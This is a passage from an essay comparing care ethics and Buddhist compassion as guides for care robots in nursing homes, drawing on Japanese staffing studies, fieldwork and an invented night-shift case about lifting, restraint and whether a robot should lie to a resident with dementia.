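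The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone is sometimes unable to survive without another person's care, as a baby, during serious illness and often in old age. No social reform could change this.
2. Somebody therefore has to do the caring. Kittay calls this person a dependency worker, whether or not anyone pays her.
3. While she looks after someone who can't look after himself, she is less able to meet her own needs. She comes to depend on a husband, an employer or the state, which makes her vulnerable too.
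4. The person she cares for usually can't repay her.
5. Everyone alive has received care like this, so each of us is "some mother's child." If the man in the bed is worth caring for, so is the woman beside it.
6. Other people, and society as a whole, therefore owe her support.

Kittay calls this principle *doulia*, after the doula, who looks after a new mother so that she can look after her baby. The baby gives nothing back to the mother. A third person helps her instead, and may need help from someone else in turn. Kittay calls these relationships nested dependencies.

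Kittay aimed the argument partly at John Rawls, who pictured a just society as a fair scheme of cooperation among citizens able to take part over a complete life. Sesha can't take part in that sense, and a mother who looks after her full time can take part only on poor terms. Kittay would add a principle to Rawls's theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that people should receive care according to need and give it according to capacity, and that institutions should make resources and opportunities available to those who provide it. She uses this principle to justify public support for all care-givers, modeled on unemployment benefits.

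The third step is the most open to doubt. A surgeon also looks after people who are completely helpless, and it doesn't make her poor. So the vulnerability must come partly from the terms of the work. Kittay can accept this, since doulia is supposed to change those terms, which are often bad. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) puts the average pay of a Japanese care worker in 2017 at 965 yen an hour, 7 percent above the average minimum wage.

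A robot can fill more than one role in Kittay's scheme. If it washes the floors so that the nurse can sit with a resident, it does a doula's job. If it washes the resident, it takes the dependency worker's place, and it has no needs of its own for anyone to support. It still has to be charged, cleaned and repaired, and if the nurse does those jobs, she becomes the robot's doula.

### Is dependence something to overcome?

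Many disabled people dislike the word "dependency." Michael Oliver, a disability scholar, argued that economic and political forces create the dependence that others blame on disabled people's bodies. A man in a wheelchair may need someone to carry him upstairs only because nobody installed an elevator. Judy Heumann, a founder of the Independent Living Movement, held that independence means making one's own decisions and doesn't require doing everything alone. On this view an assistant is a kind of prosthesis, doing physical tasks as the disabled person directs.

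Kittay agrees that societies create much needless dependence. But no elevator will make Sesha independent, and an ideal built around making choices leaves out people who can't make them. Kittay also asks what happens to the assistant's own independence if she, who does the washing and dressing, is only the instrument of someone else's independence.

That last question doesn't apply to a machine, because nobody wrongs a robot by using it as an instrument. A disabled man who wants an arm that does as he says can have one without making a person his servant, so care robots look better on Heumann's view than on Kittay's.

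Kittay would still see a loss. She recalls an interview with the comedian Richard Pryor, who had multiple sclerosis and could no longer cross a room without help. He called the illness the best thing that had ever happened to him because it had forced him to trust someone for the first time. An exoskeleton might have let him cross the room without trusting anyone. Still, it would be cruel to withhold one from another patient in the hope of improving his character, and many people who depend on carers learn that they can't trust them. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe were probably right to let patients choose how they are lifted, though someone who knows Sesha well would have to judge for her.

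### Why carers rarely get what they are owed

Tronto's idea of privileged irresponsibility helps explain why societies neglect the debt that Kittay describes. People who avoid caring seldom think they are shirking, because they believe they have already contributed in some other way. Tronto's example is the middle-class American father of the mid-twentieth century, who thought that earning a salary excused him from changing diapers.

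In *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices*, Belén Liedo, Janna van Grunsven and Lavinia Marin use this idea to criticize van Wynsberghe's CCVSD. They begin with emotional labor, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for managing one's feelings on the job so that customers feel a certain way. Hochschild mainly studied flight attendants, who have to smile at rude passengers. Managing feelings is also part of good nursing, since the stroke patient can't relax if the nurse looks disgusted. Many carers find this the best part of the job. One home aide said her satisfaction was "the only reason I'm still in it," because the work brought neither money nor benefits.

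Liedo and colleagues think this satisfaction can hide exploitation. A nurse who is fond of her patients will put up with a lot, and her employer can count on it. Other nurses work such chaotic shifts that they never get to know anybody, and they have to show warmth they don't feel, much as the flight attendants did.

They argue that CCVSD misses this because van Wynsberghe adopted Tronto's first four phases of care but left out the fifth, caring with, which concerns how a society shares out the work. Her method shows in detail how a robot changes one practice on one ward, but not why the ward is short of nurses. The wee-bot is their main example. Nurses accepted the risk from the urine because they would not neglect the children. The robot would remove the hazard but leave the nurses as short of time as before. Managers might then feel they had done enough for their staff, while the nurses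 took on the extra job of helping patients get used to the machine.

This criticism is fair, but it also applies to rubber gloves, since anything that makes a bad job more bearable takes some pressure off the employer to improve it. Liedo and colleagues don't suggest leaving nurses exposed to toxins, and they consider CCVSD useful for what it does. Their argument shows that a good design isn't enough reason to buy a robot. The hospital also has to decide what to do about staffing, which no designer can settle. Van Wynsberghe's method leaves room for such questions but doesn't prompt researchers to ask them.

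Governments can avoid responsibility in the same way. Marshall (2023), in a review of the anthropologist James Wright's *Robots Won't Save Japan*, reports that Japan's government had spent over $300 million on care robotics by 2018, when the world market was worth $48 million. Liedo and colleagues see a risk that such spending will let a government appear to contribute while the same people keep doing the caring. Wright argues that higher wages would ease Japan's shortage of carers. Marshall doubts that slightly higher wages would be enough, because tax rules keep many married women in half-time work, and over 60 percent of housewives say they would like to work more. Changing the tax code might help the nurse more than a robot would, though it would attract less attention.

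### The sick monk

Buddhists start from suffering rather than dependency, so they don't need a special theory to include carers in their compassion. A nurse's aching back is duḥkha, just as her patient's fear is. But if everyone suffers and everything depends on everything else, the relation between a man who can't wash himself and the woman who washes him has no special status. Most Buddhist writing on compassion contains little about who should do this work or what others owe them for it.

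The best exception is in the Vinaya, the code of monastic discipline. The Buddha was going around the monks' lodgings with his attendant, Ānanda, when he found a monk with dysentery lying in his own filth. When the Buddha asked why nobody was looking after him, the monk said it was because he did nothing for the others. The Buddha sent Ānanda for water and poured it while Ānanda washed the man. Then they lifted him onto a bed, the Buddha at his head and Ānanda at his feet.

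Afterward the Buddha called the monks together. He told them that they had no mother or father to nurse them, so if they didn't look after one another, nobody would. He said that anyone who would tend him should tend the sick. He also made it a rule that a sick monk's teacher must look after him until he recovers. If the monk has no teacher, his pupils or fellow students must do it. If he has none of these, the whole community must, and the monks commit an offense if they don't.

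The other monks had applied the kind of reciprocity that Kittay criticizes, in which someone who contributes nothing gets nothing. The Buddha replaced it with a duty that passes to the community when a person has no one closer to care for them. He also did some of the washing himself, although he was the most senior person there and had an attendant who could do it.

The passage then describes a good nurse, who can prepare medicine and knows what is good for the patient. He acts from loving-kindness and not for gain, doesn't recoil from excrement or vomit, and can encourage the patient by talking about the teaching. A good patient takes his medicine and tells the nurse truthfully whether he is getting better or worse, which is a practical version of what Noddings expects from the cared-for. A further rule lets the community give a dead monk's robes and bowl to whoever nursed him, because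 nurses are so helpful. This is in slight tension with the requirement not to nurse for gain. An employer could quote that requirement to a nurse who asked for a raise, though the rule about the robes and bowl supports her request.

These rules covered monks who lived together. The monks relied on lay people for food, and had left others to raise children and look after old parents. Someone using Tronto's vocabulary could call this privileged irresponsibility on a large scale, with the monks offering teaching where her breadwinner offered a salary. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a monk who goes out each morning with an empty bowl openly admits that he depends on other people, which the breadwinner did not. But it suggests why the tradition's best-known authors, who were mostly monks, wrote more about the compassionate mind than about who does the physical work of care.

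The Dalai Lama's description of compassion brings it closer to Kittay's view. *Compassion at the Frontier* (Scammell, 2025) reports that Thupten Jinpa, at a conference on AI in Dharamsala, India, recalled the Dalai Lama describing compassion as a concern for the well-being of others "with special attention to the vulnerable." Jinpa wants people to judge AI by this standard. By this description, someone who wishes all beings well should attend to the vulnerable first, but it doesn't specify whether the vulnerable include a night nurse earning little more than the minimum wage. Kittay's third step is a reason to include the nurse.

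### Is self-sacrifice a virtue?

Some feminists have called care ethics a "slave morality," Nietzsche's term for the values of oppressed people who make virtues of their own submission. Kittay replies that people in a subordinate position may have noticed something valuable that everyone else overlooked, and that those who escape such a position can easily adopt the contempt they once suffered. She also says that a carer has to look past her own needs to see the patient's, and may have to put hers off. But the carer shouldn't abandon her own needs, because then there would no longer be two people in the relationship.

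Buddhists disagree about how far compassion should involve self-sacrifice, and one feminist argument favors the older texts. According to this argument, compassion in early Buddhism gives oneself and others equal regard, so it rules out sacrificing either for the other and gives a tired nurse a reason to go home. Mahāyāna writers instead encourage the bodhisattva to take on the suffering of all beings without seeking happiness for herself. Women have been told for centuries that a good wife or mother does this, so the Mahāyāna ideal may deepen their subordination.

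Buddhaghosa's story of the bandits supports this reading, since the monk fails the test if he offers himself. But the contrast is too simple, because Theravāda Buddhists also treasure the stories of the Buddha's past lives, including one about an elephant who gave away his tusks. And the Mahāyāna writer Śāntideva warns bodhisattvas against injuring their bodies for something trivial.

Equal regard may also protect the nurse less than it seems to. If she counts herself as one of twenty people in the building, the needs of the other nineteen can outweigh hers every evening. In the early Buddhist view, her rest matters as much as anyone's, but she can rest only if a colleague takes over the shift. Kittay's doulia is useful here because it places a duty on other people, whereas equal regard mainly changes the nurse's opinion of herself.

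If a robot has no interests, it gives up nothing by working all night, so the bodhisattva who never stops helping may be a better model for a robot than for a nurse. (A robot that could suffer would be one of the beings the bodhisattva vows to help.) But a robot's self-sacrifice can still burden people. If it works until its battery dies, it can't help anyone, and somebody has to push it back to its charger. A sensible engineer would design it to keep itself in working order for those people's sake.

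Managers can also hold people to the standard set by a tireless machine. *Care Ethics and the Future of Work* (Ley, 2023) applies care ethics to warehouses and shops, where staff have more experience of being held to it. The paper cites reports of Amazon warehouse workers who compared themselves to robots, and of some who wore diapers to try to keep up with the machines. When a shelf-scanning robot arrived at Walmart, employees said they had "never felt more robotic." Care homes differ from warehouses, but families used to a robot that answers in four seconds at night may start to complain about a nurse who takes four minutes.

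### Three robots in one care home

Wright tested such worries through fieldwork. In *Relatives and Robots*, a conversation published by Danely, he describes spending three months with the engineers who ran Japan's main care-robot project and then seven months in a care home, Sakura. There he saw how the staff worked before three robots arrived, how they used them, and what happened after the robots had gone. The robots were Hug, a lifting machine; Paro, the seal; and Pepper, a humanoid that entertained the residents.

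The staff rejected Hug, a lifting machine, perhaps more firmly than either of the others, though it should have been the easiest to like. Marshall, citing Wright's book, reports that 86 percent of the staff complained of back pain and that a resident who needed lifting had to be lifted eight times a day, which makes eighty lifts with ten such residents. But the staff wanted to care with their own hands, and one said that the machine moved people "like a piece of luggage."

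The staff's refusal supports van Wynsberghe's view that lifting is a form of contact as well as transport. It may equally illustrate the worry raised by Liedo and colleagues, because the staff were protecting the meaning of their work even though this was hard on their backs. Wright links the refusal to the Japanese word *yorisou*, which Danely translates as "snuggling up" and which carers used for staying close to the person they look after. Danely had found the same emphasis among families caring for relatives at home in Japan, who talked about touch and physical closeness and did not bring up robots.

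A wearable device such as HAL might have suited Sakura better because it leaves the carer's hands on the resident, but few homes had one. *Issues in applications of nursing care robots* cites a survey of 311 Japanese care facilities in which 2.7 percent used wearable suits for lifting and 52.1 percent used sliding boards for moving someone from a bed to a chair. In the same survey, 63.1 percent lacked adequate manuals.

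The residents of Sakura enjoyed Paro, the robot seal. The staff were less sure, because it needed constant supervision and they had to deal with the jealousies, fears and intense attachments it caused. They also had to clean, store, update and move the robots. Wright says that the engineers thought of care as a series of separate physical and verbal steps, an outlook he calls "algorithmic care." In practice, staff spent less time on the skilled part of the job, talking with residents and getting to know them, and more on the unskilled work of looking after machines.

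The staff didn't object to technology in general. They kept their records on iPads, and the home later bought robotic vacuum cleaners because nobody wanted to clean the floors. So the robots that lasted did the job of a doula, supporting the carers.

Sakura was one home, and its robots date from the 2010s, but similar hidden work turns up elsewhere. Voinea and Wangmo cite studies of robots that help people eat, wash or move about, in which carers still had to supervise. *Providing Tech Support as Care Work Among Care Workers* explains that such work is easy to overlook because care workers' jobs are loosely defined and their sense of duty leads them to take on roles that aren't in any job description.

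### Do homes with robots employ fewer people?

Eggleston and colleagues studied 2017 survey data from 857 Japanese nursing homes. About a quarter of the homes had some kind of robot. Monitoring systems, which detect that someone has fallen or left their bed, were the most common, at 14.9 percent of homes, followed by lifting robots at 7.7 percent.

The researchers used differences in public subsidies to estimate how robots affect staffing. Simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading, since homes may buy robots because they are well run or because they can't find staff. Some of Japan's prefectures planned to subsidize many robots per nursing home, and others few or none. More homes had robots in prefectures that planned larger subsidies, but the researchers found no sign that labor markets there had differed beforehand. If the subsidies affected staffing only through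 the robots, any difference in staffing associated with the subsidies is an effect of the robots.

| Staff | Estimated effect of having a robot |
|---|---|
| All care workers | 28% more |
| All nurses | 39% more |
| All employees | About 26% more |
| Non-regular care workers | About twice as many, from an average of 12 |
| Non-regular nurses | About 78% more, from an average of 2.5 |
| Regular staff | No significant change |

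The robots did not reduce the number of staff in the homes, but all the growth was in non-regular jobs, which are often temporary or part-time and carry fewer benefits. The survey also counted workers rather than the hours they worked. If a home replaces one full-time carer with two half-time ones, its staff grows by one but residents get the same amount of care. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that the number of full-time-equivalent staff may not have changed.

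The size of the effect also calls for caution. In the simple comparison, homes with robots had only 3 to 8 percent more staff. The researchers suggest that homes struggling to hire are more likely to buy robots, which would hide part of the benefit. That is plausible, but raising the estimate from 8 percent to 26 percent depends heavily on the assumption that the subsidies affected staffing only through robots.

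About a third of the homes reported trouble keeping staff, and robots made a home less likely to report it. The estimated effect on actual turnover was also a reduction, but it wasn't statistically significant. When the study was published in a journal that August, Stanford University (2026) said that robots can ease labor shortages without necessarily lowering the quality of care. However, the researchers inferred quality from staffing and retention, since the 2017 survey didn't measure it.

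In an earlier version of *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka found that robots reduced regular nurses' monthly wages, which they considered consistent with a lighter burden of care. The abstract of the 2026 version doesn't mention this finding. If it holds, the nurses' work got easier but they earned less, which is close to the opposite of Kittay's doulia.

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, a later survey by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, followed homes between 2020 and 2022 and gives better evidence on quality of care. In homes that used robots, care workers shifted their effort toward "human touch" tasks, staff restrained residents less often, and fewer residents had pressure ulcers. These are correlations, and well-managed homes may be both more likely to buy robots and better at preventing sores. But the pattern is the opposite of the one at Sakura, where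 robots pulled staff away from residents.

The type of robot probably explains some of the difference, since a bed sensor doesn't need to be kept entertained and doesn't make anyone jealous. It also matters who answers the questions. When Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 managers in 2020, over 85 percent agreed that lifting robots reduce workers' physical burden. The managers may be right, but they wouldn't have to use Hug themselves. A government survey found more modest support among workers who had used monitoring robots. Of these workers, 42 percent said the robots reduced their psychological burden, and 32 percent said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. Fewer visits let nurses rest and residents sleep, though a lonely resident may have welcomed the company.

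### Robots meant to help the carer

Some newer projects address the carer's feelings. In *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities*, nursing assistants hoped that robots would take over some of their emotional labor by giving the steady, repetitive responses that wear people out. A woman with dementia may ask forty times in a morning when lunch is, and a robot can answer in the same kind tone each time. The assistants could then save their patience for residents who need real reassurance. Paro's effect on the staff at Sakura is a reason to test these hopes.

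*Living with a robot at home* reports that a relative in Canada used a telepresence robot to call a resident while a care worker was looking after her, and thanked the staff afterward. One worker said this "felt really meaningful and motivating," because it showed that families notice the care even when they can't be there. Liedo and colleagues think carers lack this kind of recognition most. The thanks came from a person, and the robot only let her see the care. The same camera would also let a suspicious family watch the staff all day.

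Another project gave the robot to the carers. *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities* describes a trial between February and June 2025 at two facilities in Noto, a part of Japan recovering from an earthquake. Staff could pick up and stroke LOVOT, a four-kilogram robot with a warm body that makes affectionate noises. LOVOT is somewhat like a doula, since it comforts people who care for others. There is nothing wrong with that, but Kittay's principle makes other people responsible for supporting carers. An employer who gives an exhausted carer a robot when she needs a week off has not met that responsibility.

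### Relying on robots too much

Kittay denies that needing help is a fault, so relying on a robot can't be a fault in itself. It becomes a problem when someone trusts the robot more than they should, or when relying on it stops them from keeping or regaining an ability. For example, a man who might relearn to hold a cup after his stroke won't do so if a robot always holds it for him.

In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston report that robots that help residents with daily physical activities were associated with more falls. They suggest that new technology can put vulnerable people at risk when they use it to become more mobile. Some residents may have trusted the robots too much, while others may have had more chances to fall because they walked more. A home could prevent these falls by keeping residents in their chairs, but their legs would weaken.

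A Buddhist would also worry about attachment. The robot will break one day, or its maker will go out of business, and a resident who clings to it will suffer. Nurses leave too, and in many homes they leave often. So impermanence is a reason to prepare residents for a change of carer, but not a reason to prefer people to machines.

### Losing the skill of caring

Carers can come to rely on robots too. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2011 that writers on care robots had focused almost entirely on the people receiving care. Looking after someone also gives the carer practice in empathy and in giving and accepting help. If robots take over that work, people may get worse at these things, a kind of loss Vallor later called moral deskilling.

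Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, extends the worry to society at large. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned of enfeeblement, in which people leave so much to machines that they forget how to run their own civilization. Rousse thinks the greater danger is that they would stop caring about things, and describes caring as a set of four skills that need exercise. The examples from a night shift are invented:

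- *Receptivity* is being struck by something before working out why it matters. A nurse senses that a resident isn't himself tonight.
- *Linguistic articulation* is turning a vague concern into words. She explains to a colleague what seems wrong.
- *Commitment under uncertainty* is acting without a guarantee. She wakes the doctor although the man's readings are normal.
- *Conscientious coordination* is making promises and holding one another to them. She and her colleague agree who will check on him at four.

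If a monitoring system scored each resident's risk, wrote the handover notes and assigned the checks, the nurse would have few chances to use these skills. Rousse wants designers to help people exercise them and to stop "catering," Rousse's term for giving users whatever they want at that moment. For example, the system could ask the nurse for her own impression of a resident before showing her the score.

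At the Dharamsala conference, Hershock tied his own worry about lost practice to the *pāramitās*, the perfections that a bodhisattva cultivates. One of these is effort, and he warned that it would be very hard to set out on the bodhisattva path in a life without it. His warning is at most a reason to be selective about which efforts to remove. It doesn't justify withholding help, since nobody should leave a man in wet sheets so that his nurse can practice compassion. Lifting seems a good effort to remove first because it ruins backs and appears to teach very little, though the staff at Sakura disagreed.

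Overwork weakens the same skills. A nurse with thirty residents to check has little time to notice when something is wrong, and a robot that saved her an hour might make her better at her job if she could spend that hour with residents. Wright saw robots reduce carers' time with residents, and Lee and colleagues found signs of the opposite, but neither tested the carers' skill. A researcher could test it in homes that had used sensors for a year by turning them off for one night, with a second team standing by, and counting how many residents in distress the regular staff noticed on their own.

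## What would each tradition require of the same care-home robot?

A care home that orders a robot has to give the manufacturer a single specification, even if its managers draw on several moral traditions. Miao has come closest to writing one for both care ethicists and Buddhists, by pairing each of the four elements of care with an aspect of Buddhist compassion. The pairings are a useful start, but some work only because a word has two meanings.

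### Miao's four pairings

Miao pairs attention with a bodhisattva's keen perception of suffering. The robot would monitor residents' vital signs, movements and moods. The pairing works for noticing, since a carer in either tradition can't help with a need she has missed. But in Miao's example, the robot responds to an old person's loneliness by automatically starting a companionship mode, with soothing music and warm stories. A man who is low because it is the anniversary of his wife's death may want silence, and Tronto's attentiveness would include finding that out. Miao also calls the robot's attention "undifferentiated." A care ethicist could agree that every resident should get equal attention, but not that they should all get the same response.

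Miao pairs responsibility with the Buddhist commitment to avoid harming beings and to protect them. The robot would follow safety procedures and keep personal information private. That isn't enough for Tronto, because a robot could follow every procedure while a resident lay in wet sheets that nobody had agreed to change. Protecting people is closer to what Tronto means by responsibility than merely not harming them, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for a failure. Miao addresses that separately, saying that engineers must put safety first and companies must tell buyers what the robot does and what to watch out for. These requirements are sensible, but they make people responsible rather than the robot.

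The two traditions are closest on competence, because in both, good intentions are no substitute for help that works. Miao compares the robot's skills to the extraordinary powers with which Guanyin saves all beings. Skillful means would have been a better comparison, because the robot, unlike Guanyin, has limits. Reeves (2026), in *The Parable of the Vehicles*, argues that people who practice skillful means have to ask "What can I do?" as well as what needs doing. A robot that can safely lift 90 kilograms has to recognize that it can't safely lift a resident who weighs 110, and send for someone stronger.

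The pairing for reciprocity hides the most disagreement, because Tronto, van Wynsberghe and Miao each give this element a different meaning. For Tronto, who called it responsiveness, the resident's response shows whether the care met his need. Van Wynsberghe requires both parties to take part intentionally. Miao, who attributes the word "reciprocity" to Tronto, connects it with the Buddhist idea that all beings depend on one another and requires both parties to benefit. In Miao's account, the robot helps the resident and improves itself by learning from him, so both grow.

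A robot can improve by interacting with a resident without caring for him well. Suppose it washes a man too roughly on his last day in the home, and his cry leads to a gentler setting for the next resident. Tronto would call the wash a failure because nobody used his response to help him. The company that owns the software has probably gained more than he has. The doctrine of interdependence can't help an engineer tell good care from bad either, because if everything depends on everything else, the robot and the man are interdependent however badly it washes him.

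Residents may hear a fourth meaning in the word, that the robot returns their feelings. The review *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations* warns that a robot that cries, laughs or expresses concern can lead people to believe this. Some older people may fear that their robot will forget them while they are away from home. A closer Buddhist counterpart to Tronto's element is the good patient in the monastic code, who tells his nurse truthfully whether he is getting better. To get similar reports from residents, an engineer can have the robot ask how the wash went and change the next one accordingly.

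### An invented night shift

The rest of this section uses an invented case. In a care home with twenty residents, the only staff from ten at night until seven in the morning are a nurse named Dana and a care assistant named Luis. A robot works the same shift. It can talk, fetch things, lift people and call Dana or Luis, and it has a record of each resident's habits.

Ivy wakes at ten past three and needs the toilet. She is 86, too frail to stand, and light enough for the robot to lift. The two staff on duty, Dana and Luis, normally lift her together, which leaves nobody free for the other nineteen residents. Dana is sitting with a dying man, and Luis will be busy for another fifteen minutes. The robot could lift Ivy by itself now, or she could wait for Luis.

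A care ethicist would want the home to have asked Ivy about this in the daytime, when she was rested and could try both ways. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would let her choose. But she may feel differently at night, so the robot should ask her again. If she agrees, it lifts her, and Luis looks in when he is free.

Care ethicists would disagree about whether Ivy had received care. Noddings would say that a home that relies on the robot every night leaves Ivy without care until morning, while Tronto could count the lift as care if it met Ivy's need. Kittay would add that Luis's back needs protecting, and would ask whether the home bought the robot to avoid hiring a third person.

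A Buddhist would compare Ivy's discomfort during a fifteen-minute wait with any fear she has of the machine. If she isn't afraid, there is little reason to make her wait. Human touch still matters, though. Miao writes that a carer's physical contact conveys warmth, and links this to *anshin*, a Japanese word for peace of mind. So when Luis is free, a Buddhist might well prefer that he hold her hand while the robot takes her weight.

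Suppose Ivy refuses the robot and starts to get up by herself, though she will probably fall. Asaṅga, the Mahāyāna master from the story of the starving dog, taught that a bodhisattva is at fault if he sees that severity would help someone and holds back to spare them unhappiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Asaṅga and Śāntideva let advanced practitioners break the usual rules when compassion moves them to. A robot has had no such training, and nobody can vouch for its motives, so Asaṅga's teaching gives a designer weak grounds for letting it hold Ivy down.

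A Buddhist who takes that condition seriously will therefore reach the same answer as a care ethicist worried about paternalism. The robot should move close, offer an arm, call Luis urgently and catch Ivy if she falls. It shouldn't grip her to keep her in bed.

### A resident asks for her dead husband

At four o'clock Margaret, who has dementia, comes into the corridor in her coat and asks when Frank will be home. Frank, her husband, died six years ago. The robot can tell her that he died, tell her he is on his way, or say something else.

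The best-known Buddhist defense of a helpful untruth is the Lotus Sutra's parable of the burning house, in which a father lures his children outside by promising them toy carts. In the translation in Wisdom Library's *The Lotus Sutra*, he first thinks of carrying them out, but the house has only one narrow door and some of them might fall. He then shouts at them to run, but they don't know what a fire is, so they look at him and go on playing. He promises them carts drawn by sheep, deer and oxen only after the shouting fails. Once the children are safe, he gives each child the same magnificent ox cart, because he is rich and loves them all equally.

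The Buddha asks his disciple Śāriputra whether the man has deceived his children. Śāriputra says he hasn't, and that he wouldn't have deceived them even if he had given them no carts, because he meant to save them by skillful means. The Buddha praises the answer. The translation in The Zen Gateway's *The Illuminated Lotus Sutra Chapter 3 Extract 5* (2021) has Śāriputra deny that the man is "a speaker of falsehood," which connects the story to the precept against lying.

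The father represents the Buddha, and the carts represent three paths he had taught to different followers. In the Lotus Sutra he reveals that all three lead to Buddhahood. The parable is therefore mainly a defense of how the Buddha taught, and Buddhists disagree about how far anyone else may follow his example. According to an introduction to the sutra quoted by 500 Yojanas, a lie, "white or black," is never skillful means, because genuine skillful means are true in their own context. Asaṅga, however, allowed lying to save someone from death or serious harm. Some Theravāda texts are stricter and say that a saint would never knowingly break a rule of monastic discipline.

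Even the Korean monks whose precepts for Gabi ban deception seem to have allowed some staging. According to The Next Web's *A $13,500 Unitree robot was ‘ordained’ at Seoul’s Jogyesa Temple*, a temple manager had recorded Gabi's vow in advance, and someone operated the robot by remote control throughout the ceremony.

Goodman (2011), in *Paternalist Deception in the Lotus Sūtra*, points out a problem with generalizing from the parable. The children can't understand their danger, so deceiving them is weak paternalism, which means overriding someone whose judgment is impaired. But the Buddha applies the lesson to ordinary adults, and deceiving them for their own good would usually count as strong paternalism. Goodman explains that Mahāyāna Buddhists thought ordinary people so irrational that they were relevantly like the insane, and he finds some support for this view in recent psychology. He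 doesn't extend the permission to deceive to governments, because politicians aren't qualified for such power, but he allows that some spiritual teachers may be.

Margaret's dementia makes a lie to her look like weak paternalism. But an engineer who applied the sutra's view of ordinary people as a general rule would build a robot that could also lie to Ivy, whose mind is clear, and to Dana. The robot is also more like Goodman's politician than his teacher, because it has power over twenty people and limited insight into any of them.

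Reeves offers a more practical test. He finds that skillful means in the sutra is always for the other person's benefit, fits that person's situation and works. Telling Margaret that Frank will be home soon could easily fail the last condition, since she might sit by the front door in her coat until breakfast. If she goes back to bed, the lie has worked, but the robot may have to repeat it tomorrow. The father lied once, after the truth had failed, to children who would otherwise have burned. Margaret's danger is grief, which could still be serious because each time someone tells her of Frank's death, she may hear it as if for the first time.

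### What happens when carers lie

Human carers often give the same false answer that the robot could give. *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia* cites research in which more than 90 percent of carers occasionally lied to the person they looked after. In *Care That Matters*, a study of nursing-home care, a woman who had dressed to go out asked where her husband was. She was told he was at the cottage with her son, though he had died several years before. Staff said they felt forced into such lies when families had already hidden the truth.

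For *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* (Murray, Thompson and colleagues, 2024), Murray worked as a nurse on two dementia wards in the northeast of England and recorded 250 lies by 63 professional carers over 338 hours. She counted anything short of the whole truth as a lie. One man asked for his wife, who was dead. The nurse told him kindly that she hadn't seen his wife and would let him know when she did, and he walked away satisfied.

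Other lies failed, as when an irritated nurse told a woman that her daughter had rung to say she must take her painkillers, and the woman later spat them out. Murray and colleagues concluded that the wording of a lie mattered less than whether the carer tried to meet the patient's needs, acknowledged their feelings and was genuine. They still held that truth should be the starting point.

Their results are less encouraging for a robot than they first appear. If a lie comforts people because the nurse is genuinely kind, a robot would have to imitate the kindness as well as tell the lie. Murray also saw mostly the immediate effects, on patients who often forgot an exchange within minutes, so she couldn't tell whether months of such answers make patients more suspicious of their carers.

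Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked people about a robot in almost the same position. In their story, a robot tells a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's that her husband, who died about three years ago, will be home soon. Of the 169 people who read it, 93 called the robot's behavior deceptive. Yet the average rating was 22.7 on a scale from −100 (disapproval) to +100 (approval). Among those who gave a common justification for the lie, most said that it prevented harm or spared the woman's feelings.

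Opinions varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 59.4. The researchers also wrote the story so that lying looked hard to avoid. In it, the robot had to respond, the woman would ask again if it ignored her, and it couldn't consult her doctor every time. The researchers didn't mention that the robot could ask her about her husband.

People who might one day hear such lies are more cautious. *To Lie or Not to Lie* (Casey, Lynch and colleagues, 2020) reports on focus groups with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. All of them rejected lying meant to deceive, though they accepted a "good lie" in certain circumstances. In *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, older people and carers considered whether the robot Pepper should speak in a loved one's voice. One older participant said, "That would deceive me, I don't want that." Professional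 carers feared that residents would come to mistrust them too. On this evidence, playing Margaret a recording of Frank's voice would be the worst choice, even though it might calm her faster than anything else.

### Trust in the corridor

Care ethicists don't have a single rule about lying either. *Caring by Lying* argues that deception can be a reasonable part of a relationship with someone who has dementia. Such relationships usually also include norms that favor the truth, which is why carers who lie often feel guilty. According to an article on Transforming Society, people deciding whether to lie to a relative with dementia most often thought about the relative's welfare. Some also considered how lying or refusing to lie would affect the relationship.

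Other residents' trust is at stake as well as Margaret's. The woman in the next room may hear the robot promise that Frank is coming and wonder whether it is honest with her about her own test results. Margaret's son may tell Margaret on Saturday that his father is dead, and she will then have two stories and no way to tell which is true.

The robot could first try saying, "You're looking for Frank. Tell me about him," offer to walk with Margaret, and let Dana know she is up. Margaret may want Frank himself, or she may be cold or frightened of the dark, and talking about him might reveal which. Noddings would see this as an attempt to receive what Margaret is expressing. A Buddhist could call it skillful means without defending a falsehood. Murray would still record it as avoidance, since the robot is withholding information, but it gives Margaret no false belief to act on.

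If Margaret asks directly whether Frank is dead, the robot shouldn't deny it. It should say that it will get Dana, who can sit with her and see how she takes the answer. The family and the day staff should have agreed on the answer beforehand, with Margaret's help if she could still give it. Some care ethicists and some Buddhists would let Dana lie, but they have less reason to let the robot lie, because Dana can see when the lie is making things worse and has to face Margaret and her son afterward.

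The home also has to be honest about its motives. A quiet corridor is convenient when two staff are on duty, and a manager could easily mistake that convenience for Margaret's peace of mind. Śāriputra excused the father because the father was trying to save his children. If a home programs a robot to say whatever gets residents back to bed, the manager's intention is the one to judge.

### A resident prefers the robot to his daughter

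Joseph is 79 and sleeps badly. Most nights the robot talks with him about football from one until three. He now dozes through Sunday afternoons, when his daughter Claire visits, and last week he told her she didn't need to come. He said the robot never hurries him and never asks whether he has eaten.

A care ethicist would want to know what the visits are like before trying to save them. Claire may spend them nagging Joseph, or he may hate her seeing him so weak. Held and Noddings would put great weight on the tie between father and daughter, and Noddings would add that Joseph is replacing someone who cares for him with something that doesn't. Tronto would be slower to assume that family care is good care, and would want to hear Joseph's own view. Kittay would notice that Claire is a carer too, and may need rest as much as Joseph needs company if she drives two hours each way after a week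 of work.

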